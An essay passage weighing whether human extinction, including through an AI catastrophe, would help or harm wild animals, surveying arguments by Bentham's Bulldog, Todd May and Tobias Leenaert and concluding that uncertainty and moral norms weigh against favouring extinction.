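The table assumes that people have reduced the number of insects and would continue to do so. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog examines this in *Long-Run Human Impact On Wild Animal Suffering*. He believes that most insects live for about a week and die painfully, so he counts fewer insects as an improvement. Some studies have found that insect populations have fallen by more than 75 per cent, but he uses a cautious global figure of 10 per cent.

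The dispute is mostly about what happens later. Another writer, Glenn, had argued that the total mass of living things would return to normal once the climate settled. Small, fast-breeding animals would make up a larger share of the survivors, since large, slow-breeding animals take much longer to recover. A warmer world might also suit insects. If so, the damage people are doing now could eventually lead to more insects with short and painful lives.

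Bentham's Bulldog replies that ecosystems recover slowly. After the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, ocean plankton communities were unstable for about 1.8 million years. Harsh places such as deserts have fewer insects than rainforests, so he doubts that damaged land would end up with more insects. If human activity kept insect numbers 1 per cent lower for a million years, it would prevent 10²² years of insect life. He is about 65 per cent confident that people will reduce animal suffering in the long run.

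The evidence seems to support about that much confidence, or perhaps a little less. What is true of plankton may not be true of beetles, and he relied on ChatGPT to rank habitats by how many insects and similar animals they contain. According to the forum post, mites and other very small animals, for which there are no good figures, may far outnumber insects.

The effect on animals would also depend on how humans died. Bentham's Bulldog expects that anything able to wipe us out would probably also do enormous ecological damage. A germ that infects only people would be an exception, because it would remove human pressure on insects without otherwise harming them. On his assumptions, that would make it one of the worst disasters for animal welfare, even though it would leave nature in the best condition.

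### Four questions about a catastrophe

A 2023 model separates four questions that people tend to conflate when they ask whether an AI catastrophe would be good or bad for wild animals. The questions are whether wild animals would have good lives without humans, whether humans make those lives better or worse, whether the lives are good once that effect is included, and whether the catastrophe kills the animals too. The table lists every consistent set of answers. Its last two columns compare extinction with human survival, counting only wild animal welfare.

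| Wild lives without humans | Humans make them | Wild lives with humans | Extinction if animals survive | Extinction if animals die too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Better | Good | Bad | Bad |
| Good | Worse | Good | Good | Bad |
| Good | Worse | Bad | Good | Good |
| Bad | Better | Good | Bad | Bad |
| Bad | Better | Bad | Bad | Good |
| Bad | Worse | Bad | Good | Good |

Extinction is good in six of the twelve cases and bad in the other six. Some cases are much more plausible than others, so the odds may not be even.

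The fourth row describes a world where human extinction is a disaster for animals. Suppose their total welfare would be −10 units a year without humans, but that humans would learn to help them and raise it to +5. If only humans die, the animals' total welfare is 15 units a year lower than if humans had survived. If the animals die too, the total is zero, which is 5 units a year lower.

In the second row, animals gain from our absence. Suppose their welfare would be +10 a year without us, and we reduce it to +4 by taking their land and polluting the rest. Human-only extinction would then raise their welfare by 6 units a year, while a catastrophe that also killed the animals would deprive them of the 4 units a year they would otherwise have had.

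The consolation claim depends only on the first of the four questions, because the difference between human-only extinction and biosphere loss is *N*′. If only animal welfare counts, *N*′ is −10 units a year in the first example and +10 in the second. Neither the belief that humans treat animals appallingly nor the belief that humans would have saved them one day therefore settles whether the animals' survival is a consolation.

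The model is crude. It treats all wild animals alike, although elephants might have good lives and caterpillars bad ones. It also leaves out farm animals and the pain of the catastrophe itself. If a superintelligence went on to use the whole planet, the last column would apply, and wild animal suffering would end along with everything else. An AI that kept forests because it liked wilderness might also preserve the parasites that cause some of that suffering.

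### Factory farms now and help later

In a 2018 New York Times essay, *Would Human Extinction Be a Tragedy?*, the philosopher Todd May argued that our extinction would be a tragedy but might also be a good thing. He pointed to climate change, human spread into animals' habitats, and factory farms, which bring huge numbers of animals into existence to live in misery. He granted that nature is violent, but thought no other species does nearly as much harm to the rest. He weighed this harm against what the world would lose, including art, science and the ability to appreciate them.

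May weighed the harm people do against the good in human life. In Animal People Forum's *Why Humans Disappearing From the Planet Could Be a Very Bad Thing*, the animal advocate Tobias Leenaert adds the good people might do for other animals. He agrees that most farm animals live and die in appalling conditions, and that it would be good if this stopped. But nearly all sentient animals are wild, and people might one day protect them from disease, hunger and parasites. Europeans have already eliminated rabies from foxes across much of the continent, though largely to protect themselves. If humans disappeared, it could take millions of years for another species to be able to protect wild animals in these ways.

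Leenaert imagines that in 300 years people might be wise and capable enough to help wild animals on a large scale. Suppose that until then we reduce animals' welfare by 10 units a year, or 3,000 in all, and that afterwards we improve it by 1 unit a year for a million years. The help would be worth a million units, so even a 0.3 per cent chance of it would make up for the harm.

The same arithmetic counts against human survival if people go on harming animals. They might keep factory farms for a million years, or take wild animals to other planets without knowing whether the animals would have good lives there. A small chance of either could offset a small chance that people would help animals. The comparison then depends on whether harm or help is more likely, and there is very little evidence about how people will treat animals even a century from now.

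Recent history gives some support to both sides. More people care about animals than used to, and a few scientists now study the welfare of wild ones. Over the same period, factory farming has grown enormously. Most conservation also aims to protect species, which often means protecting predators and not helping individual animals. One reader told Leenaert that a gazelle's death takes hours at most, while a laboratory animal can suffer for decades. The reader added that humans still treat each other so badly that they are unlikely to rescue other species.

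Factory farming can also end without human extinction. People could ban it, or stop buying its products once something cheaper and better was available. If humans died out, nobody could help wild animals, at least until another technological species evolved, and that species might start farms of its own. This is a good reason to think human survival is likely to be better for animals, but it depends on people eventually wanting to help.

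### Why these writers don't favour extinction

Almost nobody who takes wild animal suffering seriously concludes that people should make human extinction more likely. The forum post's author, who focuses on intense suffering, found while writing that the effect of human extinction on animals was much less clear than it had seemed. The author also says that a favourable answer should not particularly affect anyone's priorities. Bentham's Bulldog believes that most animals have terrible lives and wants humans to stay around for that reason.

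Uncertainty would be a strong reason to avoid human extinction, even for someone who cared only about animals. Whether extinction would be good for animals depends on whether insects are sentient, how much turtles enjoy middle age and how people not yet born will behave. If humanity survives, people can keep studying these questions and act on what they learn. Extinction can't be reversed if the reasoning behind it turns out to be wrong, and Ng's proof went uncorrected for 24 years before Ng helped to fix it.

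People with unusual moral views also have reason to cooperate with everyone else. Gloor mentions norms against fanaticism and acting alone as reasons not to try something as drastic as destroying the rainforest, even for someone convinced that nature contains more suffering than happiness. These norms apply much more strongly to causing human extinction. Most people want humanity to continue, and a group that overrode them for the sake of its own theory could hardly object if others did the same. The group would also badly damage the cause of helping animals, which depends on persuading people.

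Killing people is also wrong for reasons unrelated to the total amount of suffering. May himself distinguished between preventing future people from existing and ending the lives of people who exist now and have much to lose, and an AI catastrophe would do both. Even those who think the world would be better with fewer insects, or with no people, can recognise that eight billion people have a claim not to be killed.

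A reader of Bentham's Bulldog objected that people have often claimed to act for the good of those they wanted to get rid of, and this worry applies to animals too. A turtle can't tell us whether its life is worth living, but it tries hard to stay alive, which is a reason to be careful about deciding on its behalf. This doesn't prove that its life is good, since evolution would produce the same behaviour in a miserable animal.
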